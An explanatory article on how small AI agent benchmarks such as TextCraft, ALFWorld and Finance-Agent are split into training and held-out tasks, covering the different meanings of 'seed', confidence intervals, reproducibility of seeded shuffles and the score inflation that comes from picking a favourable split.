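# Splitting small agent benchmarks into training and held-out tasks, and how precise the resulting success rates are

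## Background: tasks, held-out sets and what a success rate estimates

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks used to measure how often an AI agent reaches its goal. The agent is now usually a large language model plus a program that shows the model the state of an environment, carries out the actions the model picks and returns the results. Each task has its own check for success, and the success rate is the share of attempts that pass. Many benchmarks have only a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, and researchers often set some of them aside for building the agent, so a published success rate may be based on only 35 or even 11 tasks.

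A *task* is one problem instance, with its own goal and its own check. The *task pool* is all the tasks the experimenter has before any split. The *training set* holds the tasks used to build or tune the agent, and the *held-out set* (or test set) holds the tasks used only to measure success. An *episode* is one attempt by an agent at one task; Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it a trial. A *run* is one pass of the agent over every task in a set, which gives one episode per task, though some papers use "run" for a single episode.

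*Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Gharzeddine and Saab, 2026) compares four methods of steering a language model through long tasks. ReAct, the simplest, uses a single agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. The other three, DepDAG, Spec-Cyc and Gen-Cyc, break the task into subtasks. In DepDAG, the agent can retry a subtask or move forward, but it cannot go back. In Spec-Cyc and Gen-Cyc, it can jump from any subtask to any other. A planner model writes a new subtask graph for each task in Spec-Cyc, and a single graph for the whole benchmark in Gen-Cyc. The main comparisons deliberately use a fairly weak model, gpt-4o-mini, because stronger models solve nearly every task in some settings, which leaves little room to see what the steering method contributes.

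### TextCraft, ALFWorld and Finance-Agent

*ADAPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) introduced TextCraft, a benchmark built from the crafting recipes of the video game Minecraft. The agent receives a target item and a list of crafting commands, and it has three actions: get an item, craft an item from ingredients, or look at its inventory. Some ingredients must themselves be crafted, such as the planks needed for a beehive. The *recipe depth* is the number of levels of intermediate items, and it ranges from 2 to 4. To make the task harder, Prasad and colleagues add up to ten irrelevant commands and leave the agent to work out which items it can get without crafting. An episode is automatically scored as a success when the target item enters the inventory.

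ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, which Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) derived from a visual simulator with 120 rooms. The agent reads a description of the room and issues commands such as going to a cabinet, opening it or taking a mug. There are six types of task. For example, to "put a clean mug on the desk", the agent has to search closed cupboards and drawers for a mug, clean it at the sink and take it to the desk. Much of the difficulty is in the search, because the agent is not told where the mug is. The game has two evaluation sets. The "seen" set reuses rooms from training with the objects rearranged, while the "unseen" set uses rooms that do not appear in training. Gharzeddine and Saab use the unseen set for their main results.

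Finance-Agent consists of questions about companies. Bigeard, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) collected 537 of them from finance professionals for *Finance Agent Benchmark*, all answerable from public information such as companies' filings with the US securities regulator. An easy question asks for Salesforce's revenue in a particular quarter. A hard one asks how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions, given its cash and a limit on its borrowing. The agent can search the web and the filings database, and store and query the pages it finds. A language model grades each response by looking for each key point of the expert's answer separately and checking for contradictions. A success therefore depends on another model's judgment, which can be wrong in ways that TextCraft's inventory check cannot. Only 50 of the questions are public, and Gharzeddine and Saab use those.

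They also cap the number of tool calls, at 30 for the shallowest TextCraft recipes, 75 for ALFWorld and 20 for Finance-Agent. An agent that reaches the cap fails, even if its next call would have found the answer. A success rate therefore describes the combination of a model, a control program and a tool-call budget. Anthropic similarly says that testing "an agent" means testing the model and its surrounding software together.

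### Why an agent with fixed weights needs training tasks

Ordinary machine learning uses the training set to adjust the model's weights. Shridhar and colleagues trained their original ALFWorld agent this way, by having it imitate expert play. Gharzeddine and Saab do not change the weights of gpt-4o-mini, but they still reserve training tasks to develop the text they give the model.

The simplest such text is a worked example in the prompt. Prasad and colleagues give their model short demonstrations of basic skills, such as heating an egg in a microwave, and complete solutions to two household tasks. They keep a development set separate from the test games. Gharzeddine and Saab are more systematic. They run Spec-Cyc on the training tasks, summarise the successful attempts and freeze the summaries, which the planner then reads before every held-out task. In Gen-Cyc, the training tasks can have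 more influence, because the planner can use the summaries to write the single graph that governs every episode on the benchmark, including the rules for moving between subtasks. Other agents keep a memory of lessons from earlier tasks, or use a prompt that someone has revised after reading failed attempts.

With gpt-4o-mini in every role, Spec-Cyc solved 58.2% of the held-out ALFWorld tasks without summaries and 71.9% with them. Summaries did not help on TextCraft recipes of depth 2, where the success rate was 85.2% without them and 83.6% with them.

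The training and held-out sets are kept apart so that the agent can't pass a test by copying a solution saved during training. For example, a summary of a successful attempt at the beehive contains the steps for making one. If the beehive were also a held-out task, the agent could pass by copying those steps, and the success rate would overstate how well it does on other recipes. The experimenter can also leak information. Someone who looks at the held-out failures, rewrites the prompt and tests again on the same tasks has turned them into training tasks.

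### The several things called a "seed"

Strictly speaking, a seed is a number that starts a pseudo-random number generator, so that the same seed gives the same sequence of choices. In agent papers, the word refers to at least four different numbers.

| Term | What the number decides | In Gharzeddine and Saab |
|---|---|---|
| Task number | Which task the environment loads | "Seeds" 0 to 290 for TextCraft recipes of depth 2 |
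| Split seed | Which tasks go into training and which stay held out | 42 |
| Run seed | Which repeat a result belongs to, and sometimes its random state | "Three random seeds" |
| Sampling seed | Which words the model draws when several are plausible | None listed |

Their published code uses the first two meanings within a few lines. It sets the generator's seed to 42, makes a list of task numbers, names that list "seeds" and shuffles it. Their tables also count tasks as seeds, but in the results, which are averages "over seeds", the word means repeated runs. A reader who mistook TextCraft's 291 "total seeds" for 291 repeated runs would think the results far more reliable than they are. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) uses the clearer label "task_id" for the number that picks an ALFWorld task.

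The word "seed" has other uses. Shridhar and colleagues use "8 random seeds" to mean eight separate trainings of an agent, of which they kept the best. Statisticians also use a seed when they estimate uncertainty by random resampling.

A run seed may only label an attempt. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent each programming problem to each model five times per prompt, and they note that the number attached to each attempt identifies the request but does not indicate order. Repeated runs can also differ when the *temperature*, which controls how freely a model departs from its most likely next word, is set to 0. Gharzeddine and Saab used this setting for the models that act, which should in principle give the same answer every time. ReAct's success rate on TextCraft recipes of depth 3 still varied over the three runs, with a mean of 82.5% and a standard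 deviation of 2.1 percentage points.

### What the success rate is an estimate of

If you toss a fair coin 100 times, the share of heads will seldom be exactly 50%. It will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, which is called the *standard error*. If someone who doesn't know the coin is fair sees 56 heads, going about two standard errors either way gives them a *95% confidence interval* of roughly 46% to 66%. The 95% describes the method, not any single interval. If many people each tossed the coin 100 times and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Fewer tosses give wider intervals, though not in proportion. With 25 tosses, a quarter as many, the standard error doubles to 10 points.

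An agent's chance of success can differ between tasks in a held-out set, so it might succeed nine times in ten on one task and half the time on another. The measured success rate therefore depends on chance both in how each attempt turns out and in which tasks happened to be in the set. Whether the choice of tasks counts as uncertainty depends on whether one wants to know the agent's success rate on those tasks alone or on the wider set they were drawn from.

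*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that an observed success rate can estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is the expected success rate on exactly the tasks in the set, and *generalised accuracy* is the expected success rate on the wider population of similar tasks. The interval for generalised accuracy is normally wider because it also accounts for chance in which tasks were selected.

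Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, describes the extreme case of a benchmark on which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Suppose it has 100 problems. Every run scores exactly 50%, so a single run gives the benchmark accuracy with zero standard error. But a different 100 problems from the same source might have included 45 solvable ones, or 56, so the standard error for generalised accuracy is still 5 percentage points, the same as for the coin.

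Real benchmarks can come close to this. Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, and on average a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Treating a model's 495 attempts as tosses of one coin would give an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for those 99 problems.

The choice can change a verdict, too. In NIST's *New Report*, the institute's announcement of AI 800-3, a chart of results on a set of science questions compares the two kinds of interval, and NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. (Keller and colleagues also fit mixed models, which can narrow the wider interval at the price of extra assumptions.)

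Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce noise, unless one wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, each chance is rounded to 0 or 1, so the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the variance between repeats but raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature. Averaging over repeats would reduce that total at the original temperature, but not at temperature 0.

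Which accuracy to estimate depends on the claim. Ye recommends estimating accuracy on the fixed benchmark when reporting a score on a published test or comparing two models on the same problems, and accuracy on the wider population when the problems represent a kind of task. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) estimates a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark by asking it only some of the questions. Miller instead treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population.

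Often that supply does not really exist and is assumed for convenience. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this about their own problems, which were the most recent ones on a website. The assumption is easier to accept for some benchmarks than for others. Finance-Agent's 50 public questions belong to a written collection of 537, and analysts will go on asking more. ALFWorld's unseen rooms are meant to represent other rooms. Gharzeddine and Saab call their benchmarks case studies, but their suggestion that freedom to go back helps in tasks that require search is meant to apply beyond 134 particular games. TextCraft at depth 4 is unusual because it has only 11 tasks, since few of the game's recipes go that deep, and all 11 are in the test. The success rate on those 11 recipes therefore varies only from run to run, but as an estimate of how well an agent handles four-level crafting in general,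 it rests on a sample of just 11 tasks.

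## How agent papers divide small task pools

Each task used to build an agent leaves one fewer for testing it, which matters more in a pool of 50 or 100 tasks than in a benchmark with thousands. When Gharzeddine and Saab make the split themselves, they use about 30% of the tasks for training and the rest for testing, except in TextCraft at depth 4, where they test on all 11 tasks.

| Benchmark | All tasks | Training set | Held-out set |
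|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, depth 2 | 291 | 88 | 203 |
| TextCraft, depth 3 | 117 | 35 | 82 |
| TextCraft, depth 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Finance-Agent | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| ALFWorld | 3,827 | 3,553 | 134 unseen, 140 seen |

They shuffle the Finance-Agent questions and each depth of TextCraft separately, with split seed 42, and take the training set from the front of each shuffled list. They keep ALFWorld's existing division. Their main results use games in unseen rooms, and their ablation studies, which change one part of a method at a time, use the 140 games in seen rooms.

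The training tasks are used only to produce the planner's summaries. The main comparison of the four methods doesn't use those summaries, so it doesn't depend on the 138 training tasks from TextCraft and Finance-Agent. Gharzeddine and Saab could have tested the four methods on all 50 financial questions instead of 35, which would have cut the standard error by about 16%. Using a single held-out set throughout the paper lets them compare Spec-Cyc with and without summaries on the same tasks.

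Depth 4 has no training tasks, yet the paper includes results with summaries for that depth. When Gharzeddine and Saab describe the splits, they do not say which tasks those summaries came from.

### Splits supplied with a benchmark

When a benchmark comes with a split, it is easiest to use that one. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *EMMA* with AppWorld, a benchmark of errands that an agent carries out in nine simulated apps. EMMA is a team of agents that learns from failed training tasks by editing its own written instructions, and it can add new skills or team members. It learns from AppWorld's 90 training tasks, and Niu and colleagues test it on the 168 "normal" and 417 "challenge" tasks. Every challenge task needs an app that doesn't appear in training.

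The split by app and ALFWorld's split with unseen rooms each hold out a whole group of tasks to test whether an agent copes with something new. Pooling all the tasks and reshuffling them would lose that test, because tasks from the same app or room would be scattered over both sides of the split.

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark, AFTER, around this idea. Its 382 office tasks are labelled with six professional roles and 22 skills, such as handling PDF files, and it comes with several splits, each for a different question. For instance, an agent can refine its written instructions for PDF files on project managers' tasks and then be tested on data scientists' tasks. But the groups are small. Since 318 tasks need one skill and 64 need two or three, the average skill appears in only 20 to 23 tasks. Dividing those by role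 or setting some aside for training makes the groups smaller still.

An official split also makes results comparable across papers, but only if they all use the same parts of it, and papers that use ALFWorld don't. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies a way of altering training environments to work on an agent's weaknesses, takes 100 tasks from ALFWorld's training set and reports results on the seen and unseen test sets separately, along with their average.

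Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-R1*, build their own 500-task ALFWorld test set. They use all 109 tasks from a set called "new_std" and 391 from a pool called "train_valid", sampled to cover the six types of household task. The larger test set gives a more precise success rate, but its games are different from the 134 that Gharzeddine and Saab use, and nearly four-fifths of the 500 tasks come from a pool that also supplied training tasks.

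### Shuffles, quotas and sorted lists

Many benchmarks come with no split, so the researcher has to make one. The simplest way is a seeded shuffle, as in Finance-Agent's split of 15 and 35 tasks. Every task has the same chance of being held out, and nobody's judgement affects the choice. But a plain shuffle can produce an unbalanced split by chance. If a pool of 50 questions contained five of some rare kind, a random 15 would include none of them about one time in seven.

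Niu and colleagues split BBEH-mini, a set of 460 reasoning problems in 23 categories of 20, by a fixed quota per category. They shuffle each category with seed 42 and take four problems for training and 16 for testing, which makes 92 and 368 in all. Every category therefore appears in both sets and counts equally in the result.

Huang and colleagues use WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites. They train on 20 tasks from each sub-domain, such as shopping or an online forum, and test on the rest. The held-out set is slightly more uneven across sub-domains than the full benchmark, because removing 20 tasks takes a larger share of a small sub-domain than of a large one.

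A paper can also split tasks without a random seed. KramaBench has 104 data-analysis tasks from six fields, and its makers label each task easy or hard. Niu and colleagues separate the tasks by field and difficulty, sort each group by task identifier and assign every fifth task to training. Anyone with the task list can repeat the split by hand, and the result doesn't depend on a programming language's random number generator.

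The training set has 28 of the 104 tasks, though a fifth would be about 21. This is probably because the count restarts in each group, with the first task going into training, then the sixth, then the eleventh. A group of six tasks therefore contributes two to training instead of 1.2, and the extra tasks add up over twelve groups, two in each of six fields. The counts by field fit this explanation.

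| Field | Training set | Held-out set | Share in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archaeology | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| Astronomy | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| Biomedicine | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| Environment | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Law | 7 | 23 | 23% |
| Wildfires | 5 | 16 | 24% |

Training thus takes a third of the tasks in the smallest fields but less than a quarter in law. Niu and colleagues average the accuracy of the six fields with equal weight, so one of the six held-out tasks in biomedicine moves the overall result almost four times as much as one of the 23 in law.

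A rule based on order has two other weaknesses. It assumes that the order of the identifiers is unrelated to the content of the tasks. If a benchmark's tasks were written in sets of five, each building up from a simple question to a complicated one, every fifth task would be of the same kind. The rule is also fragile when the benchmark changes, because deleting one task near the start of the list moves all the later ones up a place, and most of the training tasks after it would be different.

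### When two sets are not enough

A training set and a held-out set are enough if researchers make no choices based on the held-out results. But they often have to choose among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. If ten checkpoints would each solve half of all possible tasks, and their results varied independently, the best of the ten would score about 58% on 100 held-out tasks and about 63% on 35. Choosing a checkpoint by its held-out score and then reporting that score would therefore overstate its success rate.

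The standard remedy is a third part, the *validation set*, which serves only for making such choices. Shao and colleagues use one. Harness-R1 is a model they train to repair the control program around another agent, whose weights stay fixed. They divide the tasks before collecting any attempts:

| Benchmark | Imitation training | Reinforcement learning | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 5,290 | 5,190 | 100 | 500 |
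| ALFWorld | 1,380 | 1,280 | 99 | 500 |
| DBBench (database queries) | 2,401 | 2,302 | 100 | 300 |

There are two training columns because Shao and colleagues train the model in two stages. The model first imitates repairs by a stronger model, then learns by trial and error on a separate set of tasks. The researchers use the validation tasks only to choose a checkpoint. Setting aside 100 tasks makes little difference when there are over 10,000 for training, but Finance-Agent has only 50 tasks in total.

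Researchers therefore tend to split small pools into only two parts, training tasks and held-out tasks. Niu and colleagues use no validation tasks for EMMA. It goes through the training tasks once, with settings fixed beforehand, and they test whatever it has learned by the end. GEPA, one of the methods they compare it with, does need validation tasks, because it tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the better ones. These tasks have to come from the same training set, which on KramaBench means dividing 28 tasks again.

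In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) study agents that keep records of earlier attempts. Every method uses the same training and held-out tasks, and nothing that happens during a test enters the agent's memory. But they also use held-out success to compare four values of a setting that controls how fast old results lose influence, and their default value comes out best on both benchmarks. Its score is somewhat too high if they chose the default because of this result, but sound if they chose it beforehand. Comparing the values on a separate validation set would have avoided this uncertainty.

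Splitting the tasks into three parts doesn't guarantee that the test tasks are new to every component of the system. In the main results of Shao and colleagues, the repair model reads the agent's failures on a batch of test tasks and writes a patch, and the patched agent then attempts the same batch again. The repair model wasn't trained on these tasks, but it saw the failures before writing the patch, so the results show how well it fixes failures it has just read about. Shao and colleagues also ran a separate experiment on new tasks, which is the relevant one for predicting how a patched agent would do on future tasks. The repair model saw ten failures from each benchmark and wrote one patch per benchmark, and they tested the patches on the remaining 1,270 of the 1,300 test tasks.

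### Overlap and smaller test sets

Keeping training and test tasks separate is harder when they come from different benchmarks. Huang and colleagues train on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and test on SWE-bench Verified. Both benchmarks are drawn from the same collection of real software bugs, and they share some tasks. Huang and colleagues therefore remove every Verified task that also appears in Lite, which leaves 407 of the original 500.

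Removing the bugs that met the criteria for both selections shrinks the test set and changes its makeup slightly, so a success rate on the remaining 407 is not directly comparable with published rates on all 500. The smaller set is still the better choice for testing the agent on new bugs.

Belikova and colleagues adapted 56 of AFTER's 382 tasks from existing sources, including SWE-bench Verified, and kept the core problem and the success criterion. An agent tuned on SWE-bench could therefore meet some of the same problems in AFTER under new descriptions. This overlap is easy to miss, and no split of AFTER's own tasks would prevent it.

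Researchers also shrink test sets to save money, because each episode can take dozens of model calls. Choosing tasks at random only reduces precision, but using whichever tasks are available can also bias the success rate. For example, Finance-Agent's makers chose which 50 questions to release, and those may differ in difficulty from the other 487.

The following table puts the main designs side by side, with one example of each.

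| Way of dividing the tasks | Example | Training | Validation | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official split | Niu and colleagues, AppWorld | 90 | none | 168 normal, 417 challenge |
| Seeded shuffle | Gharzeddine and Saab, Finance-Agent | 15 | none | 35 |
| Quota per category | Niu and colleagues, BBEH-mini | 92 | none | 368 |
| Every fifth task in a sorted list | Niu and colleagues, KramaBench | 28 | none | 76 |
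| Three parts | Shao and colleagues, ALFWorld | 2,660 | 99 | 500 |
| Related benchmark minus the overlap | Huang and colleagues, SWE-bench | 100 | none | 407 |

### One benchmark name, several held-out sets

Researchers divide benchmarks in their own ways, so papers that use the same benchmark often have different test sets. On TextCraft, for example, Prasad and colleagues originally tested on 200 tasks. Xi, Ding and colleagues (2025) used a test set of 100 when they included it in *AgentGym*, a collection of environments for training and testing agents. Gharzeddine and Saab have three held-out sets, one for each depth.

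| Evaluation | Held-out TextCraft tasks |
|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 200 |
| Xi and colleagues | 100 |
| Gharzeddine and Saab, depth 2 | 203 |
| Gharzeddine and Saab, depth 3 | 82 |
| Gharzeddine and Saab, depth 4 | 11 |

The success rates in such papers depend on the mixture of tasks as well as on the agent, so ranking agents by them can be misleading. For example, an agent that solved 90% of recipes of depth 2, 70% of depth 3 and 40% of depth 4 would score about 83% on Gharzeddine and Saab's 296 held-out tasks, because more than two-thirds of them have depth 2. The same agent would score 67% on a test with equal numbers of tasks from each depth.

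A second agent could be worse at every depth, with success rates of 85%, 65% and 35%, and still rank above the first agent by published score. If its developers tested it only on recipes of depth 2, they would publish a score of 85%, compared with the first agent's 83%.

The difference between 83% and 67% is not due to chance and would remain even if each test had a million tasks. A confidence interval around each score wouldn't reveal the problem, because it describes only the uncertainty about success on one kind of test, not how that test differs from another.

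Even papers with the same held-out tasks may not set the agent the same problem. Gharzeddine and Saab allow 30 tool calls at depth 2, 50 at depth 3 and 100 at depth 4, and other researchers may set different limits. Gharzeddine and Saab also describe tools that accept only items the agent can obtain directly and only valid recipes, which leaves the agent less to work out than in the original TextCraft.

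Readers can fairly compare agents only when the same researchers tested them on the same tasks under the same conditions, so most of these papers rerun the rival methods instead of copying the published figures. Niu and colleagues train and test all five methods in their main comparison on identical splits, and Huang and colleagues give each rival the same starting tasks, the same model and the same number of training environments. Readers can trust a ranking within such a paper much more than one assembled from several papers.

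### What the descriptions leave out

Papers usually report the number of tasks and the split percentage, but repeating a test requires knowing exactly which tasks were in it. Gharzeddine and Saab give more detail than most, including the seed and the lines of code that do the shuffling, yet their percentages don't quite match their counts. Thirty per cent of 291 is 87.3, and 30% of 117 is 35.1. Their training sets contain 88 and 35 tasks, whereas rounding up would give 88 and 36, and rounding down or to the nearest whole number would give 87 and 35. A difference of one task hardly changes a success rate, but anyone rebuilding the split from the stated percentage would put a task in the wrong set.

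The paper also lists the held-out tasks in smaller groups, with four of 45 and one of 23 at depth 2, and one of 45 and one of 37 at depth 3. These are probably batches for running the agent, since the paper reports a single success rate for each depth. A reader who saw one batch's results could easily mistake them for results on the whole test.

Huang and colleagues describe their splits in less detail. Their appendix on splits gives no seed and no rule for choosing the training tasks. It describes the WebArena test set as "all remaining tasks", without a number. Belikova and colleagues put the whole benchmark at 812 tasks, but Huang and colleagues report results for four named sub-domains, and it is unclear whether those include all 812. Without the size of the test set, a reader can't work out how precise the success rates are.

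Of the 400 checked tasks in SpreadsheetBench, Huang and colleagues use 100 for training and 299 for testing. The appendix gives no reason for leaving out the remaining task, though there may be a good one, such as a broken file. The paper also lists 897 test "instances", or three per test task. One of its two reported scores counts tasks and the other averages over instances. Treating the 897 instances as independent tasks would greatly overestimate the precision of the results.

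A task range and a goal seed are enough to identify Shao and colleagues' WebShop test set, which consists of tasks 0 to 499 generated with seed 233. Both are necessary because the seed affects which shopping request each number stands for. Niu and colleagues store the list of tasks on each side of the split, and their program will not run if the list has changed.

Mentioning "seed 42" isn't enough to identify a split, because four of these papers use that seed and not all of them use it to divide tasks. Gharzeddine and Saab use it to select the held-out tasks, as do Niu and colleagues on BBEH-mini. Wang and colleagues use 42, 43 and 44 for three repeated runs on a fixed division of the tasks. Shao and colleagues use 42 to train a model and other seeds, such as 20260614, to split the tasks.

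All four detailed accounts omit the reason for their proportions. Gharzeddine and Saab do not explain why they train on 30% of the tasks, nor do Niu and colleagues explain why they take four problems out of 20, or Huang and colleagues why they take 100 spreadsheet tasks. There is no correct ratio, and these are all reasonable choices. Nothing suggests that any of these researchers tried several ratios or seeds and kept the one that gave the best results, but their descriptions would be the same if they had. A sentence stating that they fixed the split before the first test, and why they chose that size, would let readers rule this out.

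## Drawing a split with a fixed seed

Gharzeddine and Saab publish the five lines of Python that make their random splits. The code splits the 50 public Finance-Agent questions as follows.

| Line of code | What it does |
|---|---|
| `random.seed(42)` | Starts the random number generator from 42 |
| `seeds = list(range(total_seeds))` | Lists the question numbers, 0 to 49 |
| `random.shuffle(seeds)` | Puts the numbers in a random order |
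| `train_seeds = seeds[:train_size]` | Takes the first 15 as the training set |
| `test_seeds = seeds[train_size:]` | Leaves the other 35 as the held-out set |

The shuffle uses the Fisher–Yates method, according to *Consider a faster alternative algorithm for random.shuffle()*, a discussion on Python's website. The program starts at the last of the 50 positions, picks one of the 50 at random and swaps the numbers in those two positions. It then moves to the 49th position and picks among the first 49, and so on down the list. If the picks were truly random, every order would be equally likely, and each question would have a 30% chance of landing among the first 15.

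A generator started from 42 always gives the same picks, so anyone who runs these lines under the same conditions gets the same 15 training questions. The split seed does not, however, fix what the agent does. In *SkillGLoW*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that takes notes on its own attempts and merges the notes from similar tasks into general procedures. They also use split seed 42, but they never send it to the language model, which runs at a temperature of 0.7 and can answer differently each time.

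### What else has to match

The order of the task list matters because the shuffle works on positions. The manual page for *train_test_split*, a splitting function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives an example in which seed 42 holds out items 1 and 4 from a list of five. If one person sorted five tasks by name and another sorted them by date, both would hold out positions 1 and 4 but could get different tasks. Gharzeddine and Saab shuffle task numbers, so reproducing their split also requires a copy of TextCraft in which each number loads the same recipe as in theirs.

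The split also depends on the length of the list. Deleting one broken task from a list of 50 leaves 49 positions for the first pick, and the rest of the shuffle can change too. Many other tasks can therefore move to the other side of the split.

The same seed also gives unrelated splits in different libraries. scikit-learn gets its random numbers from the NumPy library, so seed 42 there doesn't give the same random numbers as seed 42 in Python's own `random` module.

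Even a single library can change over time. According to Python's *random.rst*, the documentation for the `random` module, a seed will keep giving the same raw random numbers in later versions, but most of the methods that use those numbers may change. Python's *r87266*, a draft of the release notes for Python 3.2, lists the shuffle among five functions that received a new method because the old one slightly favoured some choices. On the project's bug tracker, the Python developer rhettinger (2020) showed that versions 2.7 and 3.8 gave the same five raw numbers from the same seed, and explained that the functions that use them are not guaranteed to give the same results. The five published lines could therefore give one split in Python 2.7 and another today.

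The functions in Python's `random` module all share one generator. If a program sets the seed once, shuffles the TextCraft recipes of depth 2 and then shuffles those of depth 3, the second shuffle continues from where the first one stopped. Someone who split only the depth-3 recipes would therefore get a different result. Running all five lines for each pool avoids this, because the first line resets the generator. Giving each split its own generator with `random.Random(42)` is safer still, because no other part of the program can then affect it.

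Reproducing the split also requires the same training-set size. The published lines use `train_size` without showing how the program calculated it, and the stated 30% doesn't quite match the paper's counts for TextCraft. Libraries have their own rounding rules. In an example in *cross_validation.rst*, scikit-learn's guide to splitting data, holding out 25% of ten items yields three, so the function rounds up. With the same rounding, holding out 70% of the 291 TextCraft recipes of depth 2 would give 204 held-out tasks, not 203.

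A rounding error affects only the tasks next to the cut, and a reader can avoid it by using the published counts instead of the percentages.

The other mismatches can produce an unrelated split, which is much worse. If someone tests an agent built from the original 15 Finance-Agent questions on 35 questions from an unrelated split, on average ten or eleven of the 35 will be ones it was built from.

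### Publishing the tasks themselves

Researchers can avoid all these problems by publishing the identifiers of the tasks on each side of the split, so readers don't need to run the shuffle. The code and seed are still worth publishing because they show that nobody picked the tasks by hand.

A *hash*, a short string that a program computes from the list of task identifiers, helps to detect later changes to the list. Changing even one identifier will almost certainly change the hash. Yan and colleagues keep each of their four splits in a file that records the split's name, seed and size, and all their runs read the same files. The files for ALFWorld and a set of mathematics problems also include a hash of the task identifiers.

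A recorded seed can be misleading on its own. The ALFWorld file records seed 42, but Yan and colleagues chose its tasks by a fixed rule that doesn't use the seed, so nobody could rebuild the split from it. The splits for software repair and computer-terminal work do depend on the seed, but their files are the only two without a hash.

Niu and colleagues use such a fingerprint to check their stored task lists. They also generate the splits from fixed versions of the benchmarks, which is useful because a hash of the identifiers stays the same if someone rewords a question or corrects its answer. A hash of the full task text would detect those changes too.

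Some agents learn from each task before attempting the next, so the order of the training tasks is part of the experiment. EMMA, Niu and colleagues' team of agents, goes through its training tasks in a fixed order, and in SkillGLoW the seed sets both the order and the split. The published list should therefore give the training tasks in the order the agent attempted them.

### How much the split affects the success rate

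A fixed seed makes a split repeatable but doesn't ensure that it's representative. There are about 2.25 trillion ways to choose 15 training questions from 50, and seed 42 produces one of them. Everyone who uses that split gets the same training questions, even if they happen to be easier or harder than the held-out ones.

Without summaries, Spec-Cyc averaged 14.3% on Finance-Agent over three runs, or five of the 35 questions, with a standard deviation of 0.0. All three runs used the same 35 questions, so the standard deviation doesn't measure how much the success rate would vary with a different set of questions.

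Suppose that Spec-Cyc always solves the same seven of the 50 questions (14%) and never solves the others. Its success rate on the held-out set then depends only on how many of those seven are among the 35 held-out questions. Each question has a 70% chance of being held out, so if the seven were drawn independently, the variance of their count would be 7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 1.47. But the held-out set has a fixed size, so holding out one question makes the others slightly less likely to be held out. This multiplies the variance by 43/49, the number of questions it never solves divided by one less than the size of the pool, and reduces it to 1.29. The standard deviation is therefore about 1.14 questions, or 3.2 percentage points on a 35-question test.

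For a pool of *N* tasks, of which *n* are held out, and a success rate of *p* over the whole pool, the same reasoning gives:

standard deviation between splits = √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) ]

The first part is the variance for *n* independent draws. The second is the *finite-population correction*, which reduces the spread as the held-out set takes up more of the pool. When every task is held out, as in TextCraft at depth 4, the spread is zero.

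The exact probabilities for the Finance-Agent example are as follows.

| Solvable questions held out | Success rate | Share of all splits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 8.6% or less | 11% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 24% |
| 5 | 14.3% | 34% |
| 6 | 17.1% | 24% |
| 7 | 20.0% | 7% |

So the same agent could score 11.4% or 17.1% with no change in its ability. In Gharzeddine and Saab's main comparison, all four methods score between 10.5% and 15.2% on Finance-Agent. Some of the luck is common to all four because they use the same split, but comparing one of these figures with a result from a different split would be less reliable.

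Success rates vary less between splits when the pool is larger. If ReAct's success rates on held-out tasks are close to its rates on the whole pool, the spread between splits is about 0.9 points for TextCraft at depth 2 and about 2.3 points at depth 3.

The formula accounts only for which tasks are in the test set. If an agent learns from the training tasks, a different split also changes what it learns, which can increase the spread.

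### Reporting the best of 20 seeds

A researcher could try 20 seeds and report the one with the highest success rate. In the example, there is about a 75% chance that at least one of the 20 splits would hold out all seven solvable questions, for a score of 20%. Otherwise, the best split would almost always hold out six. The reported score would average 19.3%, 5.3 points above the pool's 14%. That gain is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the four methods on Finance-Agent.

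By a common approximation, the best of 20 independent results is about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, which would be 6.1 points here. The exact gain is a little smaller because no split can hold out more than seven solvable questions.

If the agent doesn't use the training tasks, one run over all 50 tasks gives the result for every possible split, so the researcher can compare thousands of seeds in a second. If the agent learns from the training tasks, the researcher has to rebuild it for each seed, which makes it less tempting to try many seeds.

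The simplest safeguard is to state the seed before the first test, along with the task list, the library version and the training share. A conventional seed such as 42 is weak evidence that the split wasn't picked for its results. If someone tried 20 seeds including 42, then 42 would give the best result only about one time in 20. But they could also keep the seed at 42 and get a different split by reordering the task list or changing the training share.

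### Several splits and cross-validation

Researchers can also make several splits and report the average, which depends less on any single random draw. In an example from scikit-learn's guide, the library splits ten items at random five times, holding out three items each time. Item 2 is in three of the five test sets, and item 0 is in none.

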